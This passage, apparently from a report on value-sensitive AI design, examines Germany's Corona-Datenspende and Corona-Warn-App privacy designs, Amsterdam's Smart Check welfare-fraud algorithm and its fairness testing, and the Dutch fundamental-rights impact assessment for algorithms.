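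| Good health | (none given) | Detect regional rises in fever as early and as accurately as possible | Goal |

A version of the app that stored donors' names would be unacceptable no matter how many outbreaks it detected. Among the versions that stay within all four limits, the institute should choose the one that detects fever best.

The limits are not yet precise enough to be a specification. Everyone who donates data owns a wearable device, and such people are probably better off than average, so the institute could only correct for a skewed data set, not avoid one. The German government told parliament in *Nutzen der Corona-Datenspende-App zur Bekämpfung von Corona* (2020) that analysts accounted for socioeconomic distortions and differences between devices, but it gave no measure of how well this worked. A checkable limit might read: "the system must detect an outbreak in the poorest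 tenth of postcodes no more than two days later than in the richest tenth." Someone would have to choose and defend the two-day figure, as with the ceiling in the tax-office example.

Umbrello and van de Poel also wrongly describe the app as a contact-tracing app. It did not record who had met whom, and PTA IN LOVE's *Corona-Datenspende-App* (2020), an article on a German pharmacy website, says that it was not for tracing contacts. The mistake affects their context analysis. They worry that users will switch off their phones to hide whom they have met, and they cite an open letter in which sixty Dutch scientists and experts warned about tracking and tracing apps. Some of these concerns also apply to the German app, such as the concern that employers might make a voluntary app compulsory. But a team that assumed the app traced contacts would spend its effort on users hiding their meetings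 and might never ask how readings got from a fitness band to the institute.

Their analysis also came after the fact, as they acknowledge, so it cannot show that the method would have led a team to spot problems in time. The app is not a strong example of a learning system either. In September 2020 the German federal government said that fever detection relied on statistical methods and that machine learning was still being added.

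### What the security researchers found

On 19 April 2020 three members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, published *Blackbox-Sicherheitsbetrachtung Corona-Datenspende-App des RKI* (Tschirsich, Jäger and Zilch, 2020). They had examined the app and its server from the outside, without breaking in. Their most serious finding concerned pseudonyms.

Donors who used Apple Health sent their readings from their phones. For other donors, the institute's server fetched the readings directly from Fitbit, Garmin, Polar, Withings or Google Fit. It stored a digital key for each of these donors, which worked until the donor revoked it, even if the donor had deleted the app. Each key gave access to the donor's past fitness records and, except at Withings, their full name. The institute replaced identities with pseudonyms only after the data arrived. Anyone who broke into the server,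 or misused it from within, could therefore have used the keys to match health records to names.

The institute's privacy notice had told donors that their smartphones would send the data in pseudonymous form. Tschirsich and colleagues concluded that donors' consent did not meet the legal requirements for processing health data. They also found that, in most cases, an attacker could intercept the password for a donor's fitness account.

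The app could have met Umbrello and van de Poel's requirement to use pseudonyms, because the institute did use them. Umbrello and van de Poel note that someone might still re-identify donors, but their requirement doesn't specify where identities must be replaced or what else the institute may store. The hackers recommended more precisely that the phone keep the key and replace the identity before sending anything, and that the institute publish the app's code so that others could check it. The requirement to "use pseudonyms" covered only part of what "protect privacy" meant, and it took people who knew how fitness companies grant access to their data to notice the gap.

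The hackers also found a conflict between protecting donors' privacy and detecting fraud. Anyone could create a new pseudonym with a postcode of their choice and send in false readings, perhaps to provoke restrictions that would close a rival's factory. According to its privacy notice, the institute kept no internet addresses that could identify a person, which made such fraud harder to detect. Tschirsich and colleagues suggested tying each pseudonym to a physical phone or SIM card, if this could be done without breaking data protection law.

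The German federal government reported that the Robert Koch Institute had carried out a data protection impact assessment before launch, consulted the federal data protection commissioner and followed the commissioner's suggestions. The institute's revised notice, *Datenschutzhinweise der „Corona-Datenspende“* (2020), was clearer than the earlier one, but did not by itself remove the keys. It described the app and the server as one system and explained that processing did not take place only in the app.

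### Donors, fever curves and a planned end

More than 400,000 people had linked a device by 14 April 2020, and the number had passed 500,000 by September. Their data were incomplete, because few people wear a device every day and Apple Watch owners hardly ever wear theirs at night. The institute could use only about 120,000 of the records for the most accurate fever analysis, but more than 450,000 to calculate average resting pulse by district.

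The institute published a fever monitor with daily updates for the country and its states. Members of parliament from the opposition Free Democrats saw no clear contribution to fighting the pandemic, and asked how the institute could tell fevers caused by COVID-19 from others. The federal government replied that the tool worked on whole populations, where fevers rise with infections even if most infected people never have one. That is reasonable as long as influenza and other causes of fever stay fairly constant. The government also called the app an early warning system that picked up disproportionate rises in infections sooner than official case reports did, but its reply included no figures on how much sooner or how often the alarm was false.

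There is little evidence on whether the app achieved its main purpose. Running it cost €81,000 a month before tax, on top of about €133,000 in one-off costs. As of September 2020, the project was due to end on 31 December, and the government made further features conditional on funding until at least the end of 2021.

### The other app, and a change of architecture

Many people confused Corona Datenspende with the Corona-Warn-App, but only the Corona-Warn-App traced contacts. Phones running it exchanged changing codes over Bluetooth when they were close together. Germany adopted a decentralised design, in which the server only distributed the codes of people who reported a positive test, and each phone checked whether it had received any of those codes. In a centralised design, a server would have compared the codes and identified who had been near an infected person.

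The government at first favoured the centralised model. Kutschera's *Die Corona Warn App eine Zwischenbewertung* reports that Google, Apple and the Chaos Computer Club pressed hard for a decentralised one, and that on 28 April 2020 the government announced that Deutsche Telekom and SAP would build a decentralised app. The app came out in June. An objection about privacy changed its architecture before launch, whereas the hackers' report on Corona Datenspende came when the institute already had several hundred thousand donors.

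A central server could have shown epidemiologists how the virus was moving through the population. The government gave up that information so that more people would accept the app, and looked for it through other channels, including Corona Datenspende. A strict limit on one system thus increased the demand for data from another with weaker protection. A team that draws a separate hierarchy for each app would probably not see this effect.

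Decentralised storage did not settle every concern either. The University of Würzburg's *Corona warning app* (2020) reports that researchers at three German universities had found possible privacy and security risks in the new app and developed their own app. *The processing goes far beyond "the app"* (Rehak and Kühne, 2025) examines the privacy problems of decentralised tracing. Its title points to the same gap as in Corona Datenspende, between the program on the phone and everything connected to it.

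The opposite complaint is that the app protected privacy too strictly. Van Basshuysen and White (2021) argue in *Mit Kontaktdaten gegen die Pandemie* that collecting as little data as possible is in tension with fighting the pandemic effectively. People had hoped that warning apps would prevent another lockdown, but Germany imposed further restrictions.

The figures do not show which side was right, because none of them measures how many infections the app prevented. The Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament, published a government count of 39.3 million downloads by the end of 2021. The industry association Bitkom (2023) put the final total at nearly 50 million, with more than 270 million warnings received, and credited the app with saving lives. Helmholtz, an association of German research centres, put the share of infections reported through the app at 10 to 15% when about 220,000 infected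 people had shared a test result, and noted how hard it was to tell how many infections the app stopped. The government switched off the warnings on 1 May 2023, and *Corona-Warn-App im „Schlafmodus“* reports that development stopped when the contracts ended later that month.

### Conflicts that a design cannot settle

A hierarchy can show that a central server helps epidemiologists but weakens privacy. It can't determine how a country should balance the two. *On the Limits of Design* (Mökander, 2021) treats this as a general constraint on designing AI for social good, because design presupposes a blueprint and people with conflicting interests may never agree on one. Mökander calls this an internal limit. It includes collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each person has a reason to leave it to others. Such a problem may partly explain the low rate of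 reporting in the Corona-Warn-App, since infected people who share their results help strangers but get little in return.

The external limit comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished orders that people construct from those that grow out of many separate actions. No one who designs for a whole society has all the relevant knowledge, because it is spread among the society's members, and the society may react in ways no one predicted. Mökander concludes that plans to program good ethics into AI are too simple, though he does not advise giving up on design.

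Mökander instead offers policymakers five principles: treat a problem as a whole, win support early from those affected, introduce changes gradually, steer people without overriding their preferences, and allow for the unexpected. Value-sensitive design already includes early consultation and gradual testing, so his proposal is partly an argument for doing such design well. None of the five principles settles who should win when a conflict remains, and Mökander leaves "Who is to decide?" as an open question.

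Companies played a large part in shaping the answer in the German case. Google and Apple make the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, so their preference carried more weight than that of any citizens' group. Many privacy advocates liked the outcome, but the procedure is hard to defend and falls short of the standard of public interest AI, which depends on fair participation.

### Starting from the Charter

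Aizenberg and van den Hoven give the top of the hierarchy a firmer basis by taking their values from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which they regard as the most widely shared set of values among member states. Human dignity comes first, supported by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. These values lead to more familiar demands such as privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and safety. Affected people then help to work out what each of these means in their setting.

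The method treats rights as moral values rather than case law, so participants may agree on requirements stricter than the law. Designers interview people, present imagined scenarios of use and misuse, and notice when someone falls silent, since others may be dominating the discussion. They also ask what purpose an activity serves beyond its immediate result. For example, a robot may lift a patient out of bed safely, but a nurse who does it also builds the trust that later makes the patient honest about symptoms.

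Article 8 of the Charter requires that data about a person serve specified purposes and rest on consent or another legitimate basis. Aizenberg and van den Hoven read it as a reason to have affected people agree on which data a task needs. If the designers of Corona Datenspende had asked which data they needed, they would have had trouble justifying access to names and old fitness records, since a map of fevers needs neither. "The institute must not be able to obtain a donor's name" is a stronger requirement than "use pseudonyms". This is again a judgment in hindsight, and donors without technical help might not have known that the keys existed.

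If no version of the system satisfies the requirements, the hierarchy shows which right it would violate, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven say the team should accept that AI should not be used there. Umbrello and van de Poel's limits imply the same, but their four phases lead from each prototype to a redesign, with no explicit point at which to stop.

The method leaves Mökander's question about who decides partly unanswered. Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask who picks the affected people, how to tell when they agree, how many rounds are enough and whether an outside body should certify the process. They present a roadmap and call for case studies to test it. But the Charter narrows the dispute, because a participant who wants to trade away equality altogether has to argue against a commitment the member states have already made.

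### What designers do with values and harms

In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how practitioners handle these methods. They built a set of 24 cards that designers use to consider values and possible harms while an idea is still taking shape. Adapting Umbrello and van de Poel's distinction, they labelled 14 cards "enabled by design" and 10 "safeguarded by design". The cards come with a library of AI capabilities, such as forecasting and detecting.

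Thirty design professionals first watched videos of the toolkit and rated it on seven-point scales. On average, they rated its usefulness 6.47 but their own likelihood of adopting it only 5.57. Most hesitated because it was a website separate from the software they worked in. Many also disliked having to score each value with a slider. One asked what the difference was between a 5 and a 6 on trust, and expected to skip the slider. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues removed the sliders, moved the cards to a digital whiteboard that designers already used, and added a map for placing two values in tension.

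They then watched 12 designers spend about 45 minutes each on an imagined AI tool, either for students under pressure or for isolated city residents. Eleven turned their values into specific features only after using the cards. One had chosen trustworthiness because the system should "feel honest", and proposed transparent data policies, audit trails and user controls after reading a card with a question about how to achieve this. Another had planned software that would suggest breaks whenever it detected stress. With the autonomy card on the board, the designer realised the software was taking a choice away from the student, and reworked the idea.

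Designers who encountered the cards on harm within the first ten minutes made more changes to their basic concept, 3.26 on average against 1.84 for the others. This fits the advice to think about harm early, but Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, and more reflective designers may have picked those cards sooner. Whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people cannot average to either figure, so the researchers must have scored the changes in some other way, which they do not explain.

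The study had no comparison group working without the cards, and its participants had time set aside for reflection that a commercial team might not get. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues see the toolkit as a support for early thinking, not a replacement for the full method, because cards and a map necessarily simplify the three inquiries. The designers relied on their own ideas of what students and city residents need, and nobody built the tools they sketched or consulted the people those tools would affect.

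## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam followed most of the design methods' recommendations in building Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), an algorithm to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It consulted welfare recipients, ran bias tests and tried the software on real applicants. It also gave journalists its code and test results, which is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few independent evaluations exist of the systems public bodies actually use. Most of what outsiders know about Smart Check comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the results, and from the history that Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) wrote in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*.

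### The scandals before it

The Dutch state had already done great damage by automating the search for fraud. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming childcare benefits. According to Guo and colleagues, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. That year, Amnesty International concluded that the tax office's unregulated use of algorithms had led to discrimination and racial profiling, as DutchNews.nl reported in *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

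In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains.

Cities had their own systems. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years seeking the code and data for Rotterdam's, and found that it scored welfare recipients on factors such as their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. Its 2023 investigation found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city eventually suspended it. Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam had used a cruder tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which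 counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass a suspicious application to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told Guo and colleagues that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

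Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share that found real errors, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. According to one internal projection, the algorithm would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Catching an error early can also help applicants, because anyone who receives too much may have to pay it back.

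The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its variables, so staff can see what raised a person's score. It used 15 variables, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for a closer look. In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city said that one employee would check whether a flagged case needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

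The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, which had two weaknesses as training data. Caseworkers had labelled the cases using their own judgement, so the model could pick up their biases, and the city conceded that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The investigations also covered only people already under suspicion. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the ordinary welfare population.

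### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The city had to define "fair" before it could test the model for fairness. Lighthouse Reports describes four measures of fairness and calculates each for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it asks | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | How much of the group does the model flag? | All flags ÷ whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
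| False discovery rate | How many of the flags are wrong? | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | How much of the group does the model wrongly flag? | Wrong flags ÷ whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | How many people with nothing to investigate does it flag anyway? | Wrong flags ÷ people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are the main harm, so each group should bear an equal amount of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on how efficient the predictions were.

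Which group the first model treated worse depends on the measure. It was harder on non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but harder on Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake.

A simplified example shows how arithmetic produces this kind of conflict. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with errors in 10% of the applications in group A and 20% in group B. The model catches 60% of the errors in each group, and half of its flags in each group are right.

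| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 100 | 200 |
| Errors the model catches | 60 | 120 |
| All flags | 120 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 120 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive share | 6% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Flags are equally likely to be right in both groups, and the model catches the same share of errors in each. Yet someone in group B who filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to be investigated as someone in group A who did the same. In general, let *p* be the share of a group's applications that contain errors, *t* the share of those errors that the model catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. The false positive share, meaning the share of all the group's applications that are wrongly flagged, is then *pt*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing this by 1 − *p* gives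 the false positive rate. If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different *p*, a model that catches some errors but also wrongly flags some correct applications will have a different false positive share and rate for each group.

The city could make the shares equal by requiring a higher score before it flags anyone in group B. Suppose this reduces the wrong flags there to 60 and the errors caught to 80. The false positive share is then 6% in both groups. But the model catches 40% of the errors in group B, compared with 60% in group A, and 43% of its flags in group B are wrong, compared with 50% in group A. The false positive rates also still differ slightly, at 7.5% in group B and 6.7% in group A.

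Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. An imperfect model cannot be equal on every measure when error rates differ, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once because it would wrongly flag fewer people in every group.

Amsterdam's measure also does not give equal protection to people who have done nothing wrong, because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do contain errors. The first model's figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data were labelled "investigation-worthy". If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have met the city's standard while flagging about 28% of the Dutch applicants with nothing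 to investigate and 37% of the non-Dutch. The difference is smaller among ordinary applicants, because most of their applications are in order. The 47% and 60% also depend on how reliably investigators assigned the labels.

### The first test, and a test of the caseworkers

The team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the cases it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The model's 15 variables did not include nationality or gender, so these differences must have come from the variables it did use.

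The team also measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison, which governments rarely do before they deploy such a system. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

### Reweighting the training data

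The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias stayed, so it turned to reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the files cover 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. A common version of the technique gives each of the 60 a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each of the 40 a weight of 50/40, or 1.25. Among the people without that label, the 40 with a non-Western nationality each get a weight of 1.25 and the 60 with a Western one each get 0.83. The weighted share of investigation-worthy cases is now 50% in both groups, so variables that only indicate a person's background are less useful for the model's predictions.

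After Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the test data. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took these results to mean that it could go ahead, "because it was fair".

However, the team had adjusted only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, a gap the city had not looked for, and reweighting substantially widened it too.

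Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been informally advising the city, warned it in a letter that a model can treat migrants and non-migrants equally on average and still flag too many migrant women, if it flags fewer migrant men. Correcting for migrant women could leave the same problem among migrant women in certain postcodes. Each narrower group is also smaller, so a test is less likely to detect the bias.

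### The live pilot

The pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023 (published accounts disagree on the months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The algorithm was meant to flag fewer people than the old process, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

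The city's evaluation was more favorable. In *Slimme Check*, an article on the city's research platform, Goelzer (2024) reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations. The lack of a good baseline may partly explain the discrepancy. Guo and colleagues write that a human also reviewed each application, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with.

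The journalists' figures also have limits. Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, which largely matched internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

### Why the bias may have reversed

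The reweighting may have contributed by overcorrecting, but something else must have changed between the two tests, because the reweighted model had treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally in the earlier one. The reweighting is even less likely to explain the change for men and women, since the team never corrected for gender and the same model had still been harder on men before the pilot.

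One possible explanation is that the new applicants differed from the people in the training files. More than half the people in those files were worth investigating, but most of the applicants were not, so a threshold that suited the files would flag far too many applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. This would explain the extra flags, but not who received them. To explain that, the link between the variables and people's backgrounds would also have to differ between the old files and the new applications. Weights chosen to balance the files might then fail to balance the applications.

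The human judgements used to measure the model's bias may also have changed. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application did not need investigating. Experts first made those decisions in an exercise with no consequences, but in the pilot the decisions were part of real casework. If staff cleared some groups more readily than others, the model's measured bias would change even if its scores did not.

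Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would occur roughly one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. These counts are invented, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the real ones. Still, the example suggests why the city's analysts could call the result inconclusive while journalists described a reversal in the same pilot. The near-doubling for non-Western applicants in the first test is less likely to be due to chance because the gap was much bigger.

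The published data are not enough to settle any of this, and Lighthouse Reports says it is hard to tell what caused the deterioration. The team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model.

### A standard that no test could meet

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told Amsterdam's city council he had decided to stop the pilot, and in April 2024 the council agreed. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. This was much less than the projected savings of €2.4 million a year, but Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for staff to have more personal contact with residents.

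According to Goelzer, Groot Wassink stopped the project because it could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". De Koning likewise said the city could not "definitely" say the algorithm was not discriminating. The city was treating fairness as a value to respect, in Umbrello and van de Poel's sense.

But certainty was an impossible condition because no amount of testing can provide it, as Floridi and colleagues point out about safety. A numerical ceiling, set in advance and checked on a large enough sample, would have given the team a test it could pass or fail. The estimated ratio for women, 1.22, would have been just below the imaginary tax office's arbitrary ceiling of 1.25.

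### The case against building it at all

Some critics objected to the experiment itself, so a better threshold or a longer pilot would not have satisfied them. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, first saw the plan in late 2021. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it.

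The Council objected to variables such as year of birth, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also argued that the project was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. This argument has some force. At that rate, 1,600 applications would include 48 fraudulent ones. A model that wrongly flagged just 5% of the other 1,552 would flag about 78 honest people, more than the total number of fraudsters. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt. But it would then have to explain why it needs an investigation to find an honest mistake when a phone call might be enough.

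The team took some of the Council's advice, reducing the number of variables and removing age, and then carried on. Goelzer describes the Council's role in development as crucial, and it did improve the model. But the city overruled the Council on the question it cared about most, whether to have a model at all. By the standard of public interest AI, the city only consulted the Council about details. De Koning doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Its members could fairly answer that they were the people investigators might visit. The Council ceased to exist in 2024.

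De Zwart's objection was more general. He acknowledged that the city had used every responsible-AI tool, but thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, other people's past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what a particular citizen will do. In November 2023 he formally advised the city to stop, because the algorithm carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That suggestion is awkward for the city because such an algorithm would use much the same technology for the same people's benefit, and a false positive would be far less harmful.

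Amnesty International (2026) has since called for a ban on risk profiling. Its researcher Alexander Laufer argues that data about people is never objective, and that a system trained on it will inevitably single out groups that have faced oppression. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) has a chapter against "statistical fixes", which warns that algorithmic fairness gives only an illusion of clarity. Smart Check is good evidence for part of this, since the team's fix for one group left another worse off. It fits less well with Laufer's claim that such harm to oppressed groups is inevitable, because the pilot wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than migrants. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews public algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

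### Should software have to be fairer than people?

People who worked on Smart Check think its critics ignore the alternative. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He pointed out that many of de Zwart's concerns about layered, hidden biases apply equally to people. The team could also argue that its process had worked, because it tested the model, found a fault and stopped after a few months, while the childcare scandal went on for years.

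Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why AI systems have to meet a higher standard than human agents, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. One reason is that a model applies the same mistake to every applicant in the city, whereas caseworkers differ and one may catch what another misses. Officials can also use a score to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Henk Kroon, who helps people on welfare with their cases, feared that officers would "hide themselves behind digital walls". A city that introduces a new way of selecting people also has a duty to justify it.

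These are reasons to hold software to a high standard, but they don't excuse failing to scrutinize caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, saw no contradiction in scrutinizing both. When Guo and colleagues asked her about discrimination in the existing process, she said the Council had always pointed it out. She wanted the city to address the cost of living, the endless paperwork and the distrust that people on welfare faced.

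The practical dispute is partly about how to choose whom to check. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but intruded on all of them. Random checks would give every honest applicant the same chance of being investigated, but they would find little fraud. If the city checked 7% of 1,600 applications at random, and 3% of all applications were fraudulent, the 112 checks would uncover three or four frauds. Any method that finds more has to treat some people as more suspicious than others, whether the suspicion comes from a model or a caseworker.

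Recent evidence from the UWV, a national benefits agency, suggests that fraud investigation by people can also go badly wrong. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports on an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the agency's fraud unit. In the region that includes Amsterdam, 44% of the people in the files had a non-Dutch surname, and they received 74% of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per person as people with Dutch surnames. A false positive rate cannot be calculated from these figures because they do not show how many of the fines were deserved, and nobody carried out the further research that the analysts recommended. The agency's board had held the analysis since the previous December, but the public learned of it only when two news outlets obtained confidential documents. "It is not systems selecting wrongly by accident,"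 said Mariëtte Patijn, an opposition MP, who blamed the agency's own people.

### What Amsterdam did about its caseworkers

The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In Gemeente Amsterdam's mid-2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because everyone has it. A second employee checks every decision on an application, and staff can take training on dealing with differences.

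Complaints reveal little about how common discrimination was, because an applicant who gets a needless investigation cannot know how often other groups get one. The city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people between 2021 and 2023, but since 2020 it had recorded only four whose subject description included the word "discrimination". Only a comparison across many files can show whether some groups are needlessly investigated more often than others, and the caseworkers' bias came to light because the Smart Check team made one.

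The letter also announced a more promising experiment, in which the city would carry out some checks at random alongside those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias played a part. Random checks would reveal errors among people whom nobody suspects, which the 3,400 files used to train Smart Check could not do. Investigators would still decide what counts as an error, and *Automating Suspicion* objects to treating random samples as the truth when building risk profiles. Random checks are still a better way to measure caseworkers than anything the city had before, though some people would be checked without having done anything to prompt it.

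Bodaar has ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applications. IJmker worries that the city moved on too quickly, without deciding what it thinks of profiling or when profiling is justified. She told Guo and colleagues that those are political questions, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". The project had been through a data protection assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms. The city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

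## Fundamental rights impact assessment in the Netherlands and the EU

Before its pilot began, Smart Check had passed the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), a long list of questions that a project team discusses and answers in writing. Utrecht University developed the assessment for the interior ministry in 2021. In 2022 the lower house of parliament asked the government to make it compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. From December 2027 an EU law will require a similar assessment for many AI systems.

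An impact assessment can supply the stopping point that Umbrello and van de Poel's four phases lack, if people answer the questions properly and someone acts on the answers.

### The questions and the rights test

The current version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), has five parts. In the first, the team sets out why it wants the algorithm, which law allows it and who is ultimately responsible. The team may not use a system that EU law bans. The second part covers the data and the algorithm, including whether the training data represent the people on whom the organisation will use the algorithm, and what its errors could lead to. In the third, the team describes how staff will use the output, whether they can depart from it, and how affected people can complain or opt out. The fourth part is the rights test. In the fifth, the team weighs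 its findings and advises the responsible official or politician, who decides and must knowingly accept or reject any remaining risk.

Gerards and colleagues recommend that four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, carry out the assessment together in one room. The accompanying guide, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), adds that at least two of them should understand the technology, so that the others don't have to rely on one person's word. Interest groups or citizens' representatives can join the sessions or contribute separately.

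In an invented example of how the rights test works, a town wants to find households that are falling into debt and offer them help. Energy and water companies report unpaid bills, and a simple rule selects every household that has missed two monthly payments. A social worker then visits unannounced.

| Step | What the team has to settle | The town's answer (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and legal basis | What is the system for, and which law allows it? | To prevent evictions and disconnections. A lawyer finds a law that lets the companies share the data; without one, the project would end here |
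| Rights touched | Which rights will the system really affect, for better or worse? | It intrudes on data protection and the privacy of the home, but helps people keep their homes |
| Specific law | Do statutes or court rulings already settle the matter? | Data protection law sets conditions but does not settle whether unannounced visits are acceptable |
| Seriousness | How important is this aspect of the right, and how far does the system restrict it? | Medium: money troubles are sensitive and neighbours may notice the visit, but anyone can decline the help |
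| Effectiveness | How likely is the system to achieve the aim? | Fairly likely: in a trial, 120 of 1,000 households accepted help after a visit |
| Necessity | Would something milder work, or could the team soften the system? | A letter and a phone call persuaded 110 of 1,000, so the town drops the unannounced visits |
| Balance | Do the interests served outweigh the interests harmed? | Yes, with letters. The alderman accepts the remaining risk that someone else in the household opens one |

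Two of these steps can stop the project. If the team finds the system unreasonable given its likely effectiveness or the alternatives, Gerards and colleagues tell it to stop the test and rethink the system. The town did this on a small scale when it gave up the visits, which would have helped ten more households but required 1,000 unannounced calls.

The result also depends on what the organisation does with the output. If the town passed the same list to its fraud investigators, the aim, the legal basis and the seriousness would change even though the rule and the data stayed the same, and the team would have to start again.

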